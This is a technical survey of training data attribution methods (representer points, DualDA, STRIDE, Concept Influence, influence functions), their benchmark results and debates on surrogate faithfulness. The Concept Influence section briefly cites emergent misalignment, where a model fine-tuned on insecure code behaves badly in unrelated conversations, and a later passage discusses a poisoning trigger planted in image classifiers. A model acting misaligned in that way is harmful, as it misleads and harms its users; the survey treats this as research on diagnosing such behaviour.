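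One drawback is that errors on "cat" and "feline" also look unrelated. Ran and colleagues therefore add a second comparison, which uses W to convert each error into a direction in the space of hidden states, where related words can be close together. In a small demonstration, they ranked seven texts by similarity to a sentence about a cat asleep on a blanket. The second comparison moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth place to fourth, ahead of two advertisements that mentioned cats and blankets. After compression, their method works on models with 32 billion parameters. Like TracIn, it estimates the effect of training on an example rather than decomposing a logit.

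### A support vector machine over a vocabulary

DualDA, the support vector machine surrogate, seems attractive for language models because it is fast and can ignore most training examples, but it has no language-model results to compare with those of 2022. In their July 2025 preprint, Yolcu and colleagues measured its speed and sparsity on image classifiers and named language models as future work. Their journal abstract also mentions language models only as a prospect.

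The method would need no changes for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. For example, it would decompose the surrogate's score for "toxic" using the same last-layer similarities that did badly in the 2022 tests.

Next-token prediction would be harder because the surrogate has one dual variable for each combination of training example and class. A million tokens of text and a vocabulary of 50,000 would give 50 billion variables. Fitting can already be slow with ten classes. In the first version of the method, fitting the surrogate for CIFAR-10 on a CPU took less than a minute with C = 0.001, but 61 hours with C = 100.

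The surrogate might also lose its sparsity. An example drops out of the sum only if its correct class scores more than 1 above every other class, and text is often too unpredictable for that. If "She ordered a" precedes "coffee" in one document and "tea" in another, the hidden states are identical, so the two tokens cannot both score highest. At least one of these positions has to be a support vector, and the same happens wherever a context has several plausible continuations.

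### STRIDE: simulating subsets, then solving for examples

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) attributes predictions to pretraining data. Like linear datamodels, it predicts how the loss on a test text would change by adding up the effects of training examples, but it simulates training runs by applying small corrections to one finished model.

For each of K overlapping subsets of the training data, STRIDE learns a correction to the logits,

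new logits = old logits + B(h)aₖ,

where h is now the hidden state at a chosen layer. B is a small network, shared by all subsets, that compresses h to a short list of numbers, and the matrix aₖ is specific to subset k. Dagli and colleagues train the corrections with three aims:

- to improve predictions on the subset's own examples
- to leave predictions on other examples nearly unchanged
- to make the effects of different subsets add up.

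For a new test text, Dagli and colleagues apply each correction and record how much the loss falls. This gives K measurements. Each measurement yₖ should be the sum of the influences wᵢ of the examples in subset k. Because there are far more examples than measurements, many solutions fit. They choose a sparse one with an L1 penalty, assuming that only a few examples matter for any given text.

For example, take six training examples and four subsets, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. If only example 4 matters and its influence is 0.3, the measurements are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The solution with the smallest total size gives 0.3 to example 4 and nothing to the others, which is correct. But if examples 1 and 6 each have an influence of 0.3, all four measurements are 0.3. Examples 2 and 5, or examples 3 and 4, would have produced the same measurements, so the measurements don't show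 which of the three pairs is responsible.

The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples. Dagli and colleagues prove that a number of subsets proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover k influential examples out of n exactly, if the subsets overlap in a suitable pattern and all other influences are zero. For k = 50, k log(n/k) is about 617. The proof does not give the constant of proportionality, and checking whether the subsets overlap suitably is impractical at this scale. As indirect support, they report that a random assignment without the required structure consistently gave worse results.

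A more basic doubt is whether the corrections measure influence as Dagli and colleagues define it. They define it by what happens when a subset is missing from training, but they train the corrections without using any retrained models. Each correction instead shows what further training on a subset does to a model that has already seen it. If the model has memorised a document, further training on that document changes almost nothing, even though the model might never have known the text if the document had been left out.

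The method nevertheless predicted the results of real retraining well. On models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, Dagli and colleagues report a higher linear datamodeling score than the strongest competing methods, at more than 12 times the speed. They also traced individual outputs of larger models to training texts. For example, OLMo-2-7B wrote a proof that √2 is irrational with the right structure but faulty algebra, and STRIDE linked it to texts with proofs that √3 and the cube root of 3 are irrational. The link is plausible, but testing it directly would require pretraining the model again without those texts.

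### Concept Influence: explaining a tendency

Researchers sometimes want to explain a general tendency that no single test text represents well. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026), from FAR.AI and EleutherAI, attributes a language model's behaviour to training data through a direction inside the model. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret. The method estimates which training examples influence the model along this direction, so it predicts a change in an internal quantity rather than decomposing an output.

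One linear layer is enough to show how such a score can arise. Let the hidden state be h = Ax, let v be the direction, and let δ be the gradient of a training example's loss with respect to its own hidden state. A gradient step on that example, with learning rate η and layer input x′, changes v·h for a test input x by

−η(v·δ)(x′·x).

This is again a weight times a similarity. The weight measures how strongly the example pushes its own hidden state along v, and it can be computed without any test text. If the similarities vary little, the weight alone determines the ranking of the examples.

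Kowal and colleagues show that simple probe-based methods are first-order approximations of Concept Influence. They report that Concept Influence and these approximations performed comparably to classical influence functions on emergent misalignment benchmarks and real post-training datasets. The approximations were also more than ten times faster than Concept Influence. However, their usefulness depends on the probe's direction. If a probe for "misaligned" responds mainly to rude language, the highest-ranked training examples will be the ones that made the model rude.

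## How the methods perform in tests

Nobody can look up which training examples a prediction really depends on. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on data where they know or have planted the right answer, or they delete the highest-scoring examples and retrain. Yolcu and colleagues ran four tests with known answers in the 2024 version of their paper:

- **Same class.** The training image with the highest score should belong to the class that the network predicts.
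- **Same subclass.** The researchers merge the original classes at random into larger ones, for example cats with trucks, and train a network to recognise only the larger classes. The top training image for a cat should still be a cat.
- **Planted shortcut.** They add a mark to some training images of one class, so that the network associates the mark with the class. When the mark then causes the network to misclassify a test image, the top training image should have the mark.
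- **Mislabelled data.** They change some training labels at random and rank all the training images by their scores. The mislabelled images should come first.

The score for each of the first three tests is the share of test images that pass. The score for mislabelled data is the probability that a random mislabelled image ranks above a random correctly labelled one. Each table cell gives the result for MNIST, then for CIFAR-10.

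| Method | Same class | Same subclass | Planted shortcut | Mislabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 0.763 / 0.614 | 0.300 / 0.358 | 1.000 / 0.597 | 0.499 / 0.532 |
| DualDA | 0.979 / 0.868 | 0.663 / 0.486 | 0.758 / 0.430 | 0.709 / 0.826 |
| Influence functions, last layer | 0.107 / 0.835 | 0.096 / 0.480 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.991 / 0.907 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 / 0.868 | 0.968 / 0.841 | 0.947 / 0.500 | 0.108 / 0.276 |
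| Random scores | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.500 |

Gradient similarity randomly projects the gradients of the logits with respect to all the network's parameters, compares the projected gradients, and divides the result by the length of the training image's gradient.

No method does best on every test. Representer points do best on the planted shortcut test but perform at chance level on mislabelled data. Influence functions do best on mislabelled data but never pass the shortcut test. DualDA is the only method that beats random scores in every column, although it does not outscore all the other methods in any of them.

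### Same class and same subclass

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed the two class tests as minimal requirements. If a system justifies labeling a picture "cat" by its resemblance to a picture of a dog, people may stop trusting the system even when the label is right. The tests therefore measure whether an explanation is plausible to users. Passing them is little evidence that the explanation is faithful to the network, since a method that picked a random training image from the predicted class would always pass the same-class test.

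Hanawa and colleagues' third test, the randomisation test, compares a method's rankings for a trained network with its rankings for an untrained one. If the two are nearly the same, the method does not depend on what the network has learned. The dot product of last-layer features, which representer points use as their similarity, failed this test. It also scored 0.579 on the same class test and 0.284 on the same subclass test. Cosine similarity of the same features passed the randomisation test and scored 0.888 and 0.636 on the other two.

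Unlike cosine similarity, a dot product grows with the length of the feature vectors, so a training image with an unusually long vector can come out as the most similar image for many different test images. If cosines replaced the dot products in the representer formula, the contributions would no longer add up to the surrogate's logit. An alternative is to scale the features to unit length and refit the last layer on them. The contributions would then add up to the new surrogate's logit, though that surrogate might match the network less closely.

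Cosine similarity of loss gradients performed best in these experiments, scoring 0.996 on the same-class test and 0.753 on the same-subclass test. Influence functions scored 0.372 and 0.309, and a version of them that normalises for length scored 0.779 and 0.659.

The subclass results also suggest a limit of last-layer features. A network trained to put cats and trucks in a single class can classify them correctly without separating them in its last layer, as with the poisoned images in Engel and colleagues' experiment. Gradient similarity also uses the earlier layers, which is consistent with its high subclass scores in Yolcu and colleagues' table.

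DualDA uses the same last-layer features and dot products as representer points, but it scored 0.663 on MNIST, while representer points scored 0.300. The two methods differ only in their weights, and DualDA's support-vector weights are less likely to rank the same few images highest for a whole class.

### Tracing a planted shortcut

For the shortcut test, Yolcu and colleagues added a square frame and a small central square to 30% of the training images of the digit 2 in MNIST and of birds in CIFAR-10. They then added the same mark to test images of all the other classes and kept the ones that the network assigned to the marked class.

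On MNIST, the top representer point was a marked image every time. On CIFAR-10, the mark usually failed to change the network's prediction, which left only 72 test images. Representer points passed the test on 43 of them, gradient similarity on 36 and DualDA on 31, so the order of the three methods on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. DualDA's result also depends on its setting C. In the later MNIST experiments, it failed completely with some values of C and scored perfectly with others.

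Influence functions did worse than random scores, which would pick a marked image 3% of the time. This is probably because influence functions favour training examples with a high loss. The mark makes an image easy to classify, so marked training images have a low loss and small gradients.

Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. About 1,800 of the MNIST training images had the mark, so removing one of them would hardly change what the network learned about the mark. A method that estimates leave-one-out effects should therefore score each marked image near zero. A method that passes the test can lead a person to a pattern shared by many training images, but the top-ranked image may not matter much on its own.

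### Finding mislabelled examples

Yeh and colleagues tested representer points on mislabelled data with a logistic regression that separates automobiles from horses in CIFAR-10. They flipped 40% of the training labels, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated inspector then checked the training images in order of the absolute value of each image's weight for its own label, and corrected any wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues then retrained the model on the partly corrected data and measured its accuracy again.

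On average over five random splits, representer weights found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and correcting those labels gave higher test accuracy than correcting the ones found with influence functions. Both methods did better than checking labels at random.

This test uses only the weights, not the similarities, and ranking images by the weight for their own label is the same as ranking them by loss. The result therefore provides little evidence about the decomposition. It also differs from the result of Koh and Liang's spam experiment, in which ranking by influence worked better than ranking by loss.

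Sui and colleagues repeated the test on the same two CIFAR-10 classes with a ResNet, and on film reviews with a recurrent network. They flipped 20% to 30% of the labels and ranked each example by the size of its contribution to its own prediction. After the inspector checked 40% of the images, the local Jacobian expansion had found about 60 more wrong labels than representer points, an advantage of 3%. On film reviews the advantage was about 1%, or 35 labels. They also tried an XGBoost model of credit risk, to which representer points do not apply, and their method slightly outperformed influence functions.

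In both papers, representer points perform clearly better than chance and close to the best method. However, Yolcu and colleagues report scores of 0.499 and 0.532, which contradict this.

Their other scores on mislabelled data are easier to understand. DualDA gives similar weights to all training images inside the margin, whether they are mislabelled or merely ambiguous, so it should do only moderately well. Gradient similarity puts mislabelled images near the bottom of the list, so its score of 0.108 is far below chance, and reversing the list would raise it to 0.892.

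### Why the results for representer points conflict

The three papers rank the training examples differently:

- Yeh and colleagues use the size of the example's own weight, |αᵢ|.
- Sui and colleagues use the size of its contribution to its own prediction, |αᵢ| φ(xᵢ)·φ(xᵢ). They note that for representer points this selects the same examples as |αᵢ|.
- Yolcu and colleagues add up the sizes of its contributions to the predictions for all the test images. They apply this rule to every method so that the comparison is uniform.

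The summed rule could rank mislabelled images below correctly labelled ones. With two classes, an example's weights for the two logits have the same size, so if no similarity is negative, its score is |αᵢ| times its total similarity to the test set. For example, a mislabelled image with unusual features, a weight of 0.9 and a total similarity of 100 would score 90. A correctly labelled, typical image with a weight of 0.1 and a total similarity of 1,000 would score 100 and rank higher.

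But this requires a tenfold difference in similarity, and influence functions still scored 0.991 and 0.907 under the same ranking rule. That comparison isn't decisive, because the inverse Hessian magnifies unusual directions in feature space and may offset the advantage of typical images. Still, the ranking rule alone seems unlikely to reduce a good method's score to chance.

Another possible explanation is the target the surrogate was fitted to. In this test, Yeh and colleagues fitted theirs to the labels, so a mislabeled image tends to have a large weight. In their procedure for networks that are already trained, the weights depend on the gap between the network's probability and the surrogate's, and a wrong label affects them only through what the network has learned. Yolcu and colleagues used Yeh and colleagues' code but don't make clear which target they chose.

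The same-class scores suggest that the representer point weights did not come from a fit to the labels. The networks in these tests have last-layer features that are never negative, so with weights fitted to the labels, only training images labelled with the predicted class can raise that class's logit. The top representer point would then always belong to the predicted class. The same argument applies to DualDA, which scored 0.979 and 0.868, exactly the same as gradient similarity. These are probably the highest possible scores, if the test counted the test image's true class and the network was right on 97.9% and 86.8% of the images. Representer points scored only 0.763 and 0.614.

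If so, there would be no reason to expect mislabelled images to stand out under any of the three ranking rules. Computing both kinds of weight for one network and ranking the images by each rule would test this.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) also compare methods in *dattri*, an open-source library for data attribution. They take the weights from the derivative of the training loss and rank each training example by its score for itself. Representer points did much better than chance for a logistic regression on MNIST, and better than chance for a small three-layer network. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, only TRAK did better than chance. These results agree with Yeh and colleagues' on simple models. They do not show which of the two explanations is correct, because both the weights and the ranking rule may differ from Yolcu and colleagues'.

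Deng and colleagues also point out that the cosine similarity of gradients cannot find mislabelled data by this rule, since every example's cosine similarity to itself is 1. The same measure did best in Hanawa and colleagues' class tests. Dividing by the length of the gradient keeps outliers from dominating the list, but it also removes the difference in length that sets mislabelled examples apart.

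### Deleting examples and retraining

Tsai and colleagues tested whether training examples affect the prediction, which the tests described so far do not check. For each test input, they removed the training examples that a method rated most inhibitory, retrained the network and measured how much the output rose. The method's score is the average rise after removing 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the training set. A higher score means that the method found examples that had actually lowered the output.

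The tests used four two-class problems: the digits 1 and 5, airplanes and automobiles, toxic and non-toxic comments, and world and sports news. The classifiers were convolutional networks with three layers. Each result is an average over ten test inputs for each of 50 networks on the image problems, or 200 networks on the text problems. The image experiments alone took 11,000 training runs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
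|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer kernel, accumulated weights | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tangent kernel, accumulated weights | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| TracIn | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The accumulated weights are the tracking representers described earlier, which add up an example's loss derivatives over training. In the text experiments, influence functions used only the last layer because the networks had too many parameters for the full calculation.

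Representer points beat random removal on every dataset, but on CIFAR-10 they scored about half as high as influence functions or the tangent kernel with accumulated weights. The 95% confidence intervals for the latter two methods overlap, so it is uncertain which did better. On MNIST, representer points and influence functions did about equally well, and TracIn scored highest.

The last-layer features are only part of the problem. The method in the second row of the table keeps the similarity that representer points use but changes the weights, which raises the score on all four datasets and more than triples it on toxic comments. Replacing the last-layer kernel with the tangent kernel raises the score further on CIFAR-10 and toxic comments but makes little difference on MNIST.

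Tsai and colleagues also compared the three kinds of weight with the tangent kernel held fixed. Weights from a fitted surrogate did worst, scoring 1.88 on MNIST and 2.27 on CIFAR-10. Derivatives of the network's own loss at the end of training scored 2.41 and 2.81, and accumulated weights scored 3.52 and 3.26. They suggest that the loss is nearly flat at the end of training, so its derivatives there carry less information about which examples mattered earlier in training. They fitted the surrogates with a single regularisation strength, λ = 0.02. Another value might have given better results, since representer points can change a great deal with λ.

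Part of every method's score may come from a change in class balance. In a two-class problem, most inhibitory examples probably come from the class opposite to the prediction. If all of them do, removing 10% of the training set removes about a fifth of that class, which could raise the output even if the method chose badly within the class. Random removal doesn't have this effect because it takes examples from both classes, so a fairer baseline would be to remove random examples from the opposite class. The problem affects comparisons between methods less, provided that they remove similar numbers from each class.

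The results also apply to groups of 200 to 1,200 examples. A method can do well in these tests without identifying any single example whose removal matters. The scores do not measure how close the sum of the contributions is to the model's output.

### Later benchmarks

*dattri* includes two other tests based on retraining: the correlation between a method's scores and true leave-one-out effects, and the linear datamodeling score. The training sets are small, with about 4,000 to 5,000 examples each. For the leave-one-out test on MNIST, Deng and colleagues trained 5,000 logistic regressions and 5,000 small networks, each without one of the training images. For the linear datamodeling score, they retrained on random halves of the data.

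With logistic regression, representer points did better than chance on both measures, but influence functions and TRAK did much better. Logistic regression is the most favourable case for representer points, because the features are the inputs themselves and retraining cannot change them. With neural networks, representer points did no better than chance on either measure.

No method predicted leave-one-out effects in the small network, which is unsurprising given how much chance affects training. The linear datamodeling score was more informative, and TRAK scored highest on it when averaged over 50 networks. TRAK was also the only method with a meaningful score on three larger tasks: a ResNet-9 for two CIFAR-10 classes, a transformer that generates music and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Influence functions required too much computation on these tasks.

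More recent work covers larger models and other definitions of importance. *dattri-LLM* (2026) extends this kind of library to large language models and includes a comparison with counterfactual retraining. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses a kernel surrogate, a Gaussian process built on the network's gradients. It scores a group of training examples by how much removing the group would increase the surrogate's uncertainty about a test input, and does not split the surrogate's output into contributions.

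This definition can identify duplicates, because removing one copy adds little uncertainty and removing both adds more. It would be a poor way to find mislabelled data, however, because in standard Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on the training inputs and not on their labels. Tailor and colleagues present this as an advantage, since examples score highly for reducing uncertainty rather than for having noisy labels. They report competitive results in tests that involve retraining, finding training examples known to be relevant, and choosing small training sets.

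None of these benchmarks measures whether the explanations help people. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) and *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) focus on the people who would use the explanations. Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report that people were more confident in a prediction when they saw similar examples than when they saw which features had contributed to it. But greater confidence helps only when the prediction is right. For representer points, a more useful experiment would be to show people the excitatory and inhibitory examples for a set of predictions and measure whether they became better at spotting the network's mistakes.

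## What the decomposition does and does not reveal

The sum of representer point contributions does not by itself show how much of an output depends on a given training example. If one example contributes 3 to an output of 2.5, it does not follow that the example supplied that share of the output, or that the output would fall by 3 without it. The sum also does not show that a short list of examples is the whole explanation, or that the network works by comparing new inputs with stored examples.

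We can check the claims about shares and removals on the small regression that introduced representer points. Its training examples 1, 2 and 3 have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the fitted last layer is w = (1.5, −0.5). For a test input with features (2, 1), the three examples contribute 1, −1.5 and 3 to the prediction.

### Many sums for the same output

The weights behind those contributions are 0.5, −1.5 and 1. Adding (1, 1, −1) to them gives 1.5, −0.5 and 0, and the contributions become 3, −0.5 and 0. They still sum to 2.5, but example 3, which had the largest contribution, now contributes nothing, and example 1 has the largest instead. The features of example 3 are the sum of the features of examples 1 and 2, so the changes cancel in w and the output stays the same for every test input.

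Tsai and colleagues prove in general that adding any vector in the null space of the similarity matrix to the weights leaves the surrogate unchanged. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and let v be a vector with Kv = 0. Adding v to the weights adds the function Σᵢ vᵢK(xᵢ, x) to the surrogate. The squared norm of that function is vᵀKv, which is zero, so the function is zero everywhere. Both sets of weights therefore give the same outputs, and comparing outputs cannot show which set is right.

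The null space is large when there are many more examples than features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and a ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer features, so the weights can change in at least 49,488 independent directions without affecting the outputs. Kernels with longer feature vectors leave fewer such directions. Engel and colleagues' projected pseudo kernel, with 10,240 numbers per image, leaves at least 39,760. The full tangent kernel may leave none, but if some directions are nearly null, large weight changes along them will still barely affect the outputs.

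Getting a single answer therefore takes an extra rule. The table applies three possible rules to the same fitted layer.

| Rule for choosing the weights | Weights of examples 1, 2, 3 | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of each example's loss | 0.5, −1.5, 1 | 1, −1.5, 3 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 1.17, −0.83, 0.33 | 2.33, −0.83, 1 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | 1.5, −0.5, 0 | 3, −0.5, 0 |

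Representer points weight each example by the loss derivative, with a scale that depends on the penalty. Tsai and colleagues prefer this solution because it measures how sensitive the loss is to the surrogate's prediction on each example. The choice is reasonable because an example that the model fits perfectly gets no weight, and identical examples with the same label get equal weights. Adding a vector from the null space could change such a pair's weights from 1 and 1 to 100 and −98. The representer weights also measure each example's pull on W at the stationary point.

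However, the pulls depend on how the last layer was trained, and different training can produce the same layer. Suppose the training loss multiplied the squared error of example 1 by 3 and that of example 2 by 1/3, and left out example 3. The fitted layer would again be (1.5, −0.5), so the model would be the same function, but the derivative rule would now give the three examples weights of 1.5, −0.5 and 0.

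This makes the derivative rule a principled choice when the network's last layer was trained with the same loss and penalty. When the surrogate imitates a finished network, whoever fits the surrogate chooses the loss and penalty. Yolcu and colleagues defend their support vector machine on the grounds that gradient descent tends to maximise margins. That is a reason to expect the network's last layer to be similar to the support vector machine's after long training, but a weaker reason to accept one particular set of weights for a network that stopped well short of that limit.

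The similarities also depend on a choice of scale for each feature. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and bias that feed into a last-layer feature doubles that feature, and halving its weight in w then keeps the network's outputs the same. But if we double the second feature in the small regression and refit with the same penalty, the contributions become 0.87, −5.22 and 6.78. Their sum is 2.43, close to the original 2.5, although two of the three contributions have more than doubled.

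### Contributions and removal effects

The next table shows what happens to the output at (2, 1) after removing one example and refitting the last layer, with the total penalty unchanged.

| Example removed | Contribution of 1 | Contribution of 2 | Contribution of 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | – | −1.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | – | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | – | 1.0 |

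If the other contributions stayed the same, removing example 3 would lower the output by 3. The actual drop is 1.5, because example 1's contribution doubles and example 2's becomes less negative. Removing example 1 lowers the output by 0.5, half its contribution. Removing example 2 raises the output by only 0.3, although its contribution was −1.5. Example 2's contribution is larger in magnitude than example 1's, but removing it changes the output least.

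One advantage of removal effects over contributions is that they do not depend on the choice of weights, because moving along the null space changes neither the fitted layer nor the result of refitting it. Removal effects do depend on what else stays fixed. If the objective averages the loss and multiplies the penalty by a constant λ, shrinking the training set weakens the penalty relative to the total loss. Removing example 1 then leaves the output almost unchanged, at 2.52.

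Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to account for the response of the other examples. With the total penalty fixed, they estimate changes of −0.31, +0.19 and −0.75 for examples 1, 2 and 3, compared with true changes of −0.5, +0.3 and −1.5. The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are too small in magnitude because the formula assumes a small change to the training data, and here each example is a third of that data.

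All of these calculations also hold the features fixed. When the weights come from the label loss, the deer photographs that trained an early layer to detect antlers may contribute almost nothing once the network predicts their labels with near certainty. Retraining the whole network without those photographs could still change the prediction for every deer.

### The top of the list and the rest of the data

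Engel and colleagues found that the three or five training examples people usually look at, those with the largest contributions, can be a tiny part of the sum. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, they plotted the distribution of contributions to the "dog" logit within each class of training images. In all such plots, the class averages lay between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a handful of images never dominated. They conclude that the bulk of the data drives the classification, that the assumption that a few examples suffice is "misguided", and that showing only the top images is potentially misleading.

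For example, if 5,000 training images of dogs contribute 0.002 each on average, they add 10 to the "dog" logit. Ten images with five times the average contribution would together supply only 0.1, or 1% of that total.

The position of the average is not strong evidence by itself. If 70 of 100 images contribute nothing, 29 contribute 1.2 each and one contributes 65.2, the average is 1. That is below the 75th percentile of 1.2, yet one image supplies about two thirds of the total. Engel and colleagues also inspected the outliers and found them small, but the share of the total from the top 10 or 100 images would be more direct evidence.

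The kernel also affects how widely the contributions spread. Engel and colleagues attribute the pattern to their use of cosine similarity, and they saw the same difference between normalised and unnormalised versions of every kernel they compared. Each contribution also includes an equal share of the offset, which adds a little to the bulk.

Support vector surrogates can make a prediction seem to depend on only a few training examples, because most examples can have a weight of exactly zero. But the user controls this sparsity through the parameter C, and Yolcu and colleagues warn that too few examples might not capture all aspects of the network's behaviour.

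The last layer can be written as either a sparse or a widely spread sum over training images. If the training features span all 512 dimensions, some set of 512 images is enough to write every row of W exactly, with zero weight on the other 49,488. Other exact sums put small weights on nearly all 50,000. The short sum may contain large terms that cancel, and the long one is hard to read, but both give the same outputs. The choice of surrogate therefore imposes any sparsity in the sum, and much of the spread. Engel and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbour surrogates might recover a sparse explanation, but that sparsity would also come from the choice of surrogate.

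Retraining without a few examples can show whether a prediction depends on them in a different sense, which is whether removing them changes the predicted class. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, removing small groups of images caused misclassifications. This result is compatible with Engel and colleagues' finding, because thousands of images can supply most of a logit while a few hundred account for the top class's lead over the runner-up.

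### Matching outputs and matching computation

A surrogate that reproduces all of a network's outputs may still compute them differently from the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

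By this standard, a last-layer surrogate matches the network perfectly up to φ(x), because it uses the network's own layers. The network then multiplies φ(x) by W. It does not retrieve training images or compare the new input with them, and αᵢφ(xᵢ)·φ(x) does not normally appear among its activations. The sum gives the same logit through a much longer calculation. It describes how one could assemble W from training examples, so it explains where the last layer came from rather than the steps the network takes.

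Surrogates built from the whole network's gradients are further from the network's own computation. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the surrogate "reasons" as the network does. They offer its structure as a potential explanation and say that, in the most limited view, this is an assumption to test for each new pair of network and surrogate.

Their poisoning experiment shows that the assumption can fail badly. The last-layer surrogate's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points below the network's on clean test images, but 81 points below on images with a yellow square. The square made the network give the planted label, so accuracy on these images presumably means giving that label, which the surrogate usually did not do. Decomposing the surrogate's logits would therefore usually explain a prediction that the network did not make, on the images that somebody investigating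 the attack would care about.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of models behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but were less faithful on others, such as code in programming languages the models had not seen. The simplified versions often underestimated how well the original model would generalise. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched regression networks on average but missed the networks' gains in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

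Two full networks can also give similar answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, they recorded the log-odds of the answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the changes, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences.

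That experiment concerns parts of the input rather than training examples, but it bears on how people test surrogates. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation of the log-odds was 0.66 over all questions. Within the two groups of questions that shared a correct answer, it was only 0.42 and 0.35, so much of the overall agreement was about which answer was right. The gap between the two kinds of agreement also narrowed within these groups, and it reversed when both models were correct. Measuring the correlation separately for each class would also be a stricter test of the near-perfect match that Yeh and colleagues report.

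Critics argue that surrogates rationalise a network's predictions instead of explaining them, because surrogates use a different algorithm from the network and sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalization objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. The concern about algorithms applies to representer points, but the concern about outputs does not if the network was trained with the penalty to an exact stationary point, because the sum then equals the logits.

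Fleisher replies that scientists routinely learn from idealised models, which deliberately misrepresent their subject. On this view, a model can help us understand a network without matching it perfectly or using a similar algorithm. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, likewise argues that approximations can advance science if researchers acknowledge their limits and test the hypotheses they suggest. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood is not itself the problem but wants researchers to check whether each distortion is a successful idealisation or a deceptive one. She finds that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations can fail this check.

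Sullivan's condition seems right, and whether a surrogate meets it depends on the question. Ignoring friction barely affects a calculation of how long a pendulum takes to swing, but it makes it impossible to explain why the pendulum stops. Similarly, freezing the features is harmless when asking which training images the trained network represents as similar to a test image, but it may give a wrong answer when asking what the network would have learned without those images.

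Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that perfectly predicts a natural phenomenon does not show how the phenomenon works, because a network can predict accurately without sharing the phenomenon's structure. The explanation can at most suggest how the phenomenon might work, and even that suggestion needs support from other evidence. A similar limit applies when a surrogate is used to explain a network. A surrogate that matches the network's outputs shows one way they could arise from the training examples, but establishing that they do arise that way requires other evidence. This evidence is easier to get for a network than for most natural phenomena, because researchers can inspect the network's activations and retrain it on different data.

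### Similar examples with conflicting labels

The similarities are the most dependable part of the decomposition. Moving along the null space does not change them, and they come from the trained network's features or gradients, although they depend on how its parameters scale those features. They also reflect what the network learned. In Tsai and colleagues' deletion tests on CIFAR-10, with the same accumulated weights, the tangent kernel scored 1.35 when computed before training and 3.26 when computed afterwards. On MNIST, the difference was small.

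Different kernels show different parts of what the network learned. Engel and colleagues compared the training images that each kernel scored as most similar to a test image, and found that the trace kernel reflected conceptual similarities more than the last-layer kernel did. They suspect that neural collapse had removed much of the variation within each class from the last layer. They also found that the kernel combining several layers often gave the highest scores to images with similar backgrounds, though this may depend on which layers they sampled.

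Combined with weights fitted to the labels, the similarities can also reveal conflicts in the data. A large negative contribution to the "antelope" logit comes from a training image that has another label and features similar to those of the test image, but to which the model still gives a noticeable probability of being an antelope. Such an image may be mislabelled, ambiguous or merely difficult. Finding these images is useful for cleaning a dataset, because a person can look at each one and judge its label whether or not the sum correctly explains the prediction.

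Yeh and colleagues' antelope case is the best-known example of such a conflict. Their network misclassified 15 of 181 antelope test images, 12 of them as deer. The top inhibitory examples for all 12 included the same four training images, which showed antelopes but had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant". Yeh and colleagues concluded that the network had learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear with other large objects.

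They also predicted that the network would label most of the antelope training images it misclassified as deer, since it had labelled one of the four images that way too. It had misclassified 8 of 863, and it labelled 6 of those 8 as deer. This confirms that the network tends to confuse antelopes with deer, which the test images had already shown, but it does not show that the four images caused the confusion.

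The shared list is weaker evidence than it looks, because representer points often give nearly the same list for every test image of a predicted class. Yeh and colleagues do not report whether the four images were also among the top inhibitory examples for the 166 antelopes that the network classified correctly. If they were, the four images would not explain what was different about the 12 mistakes.

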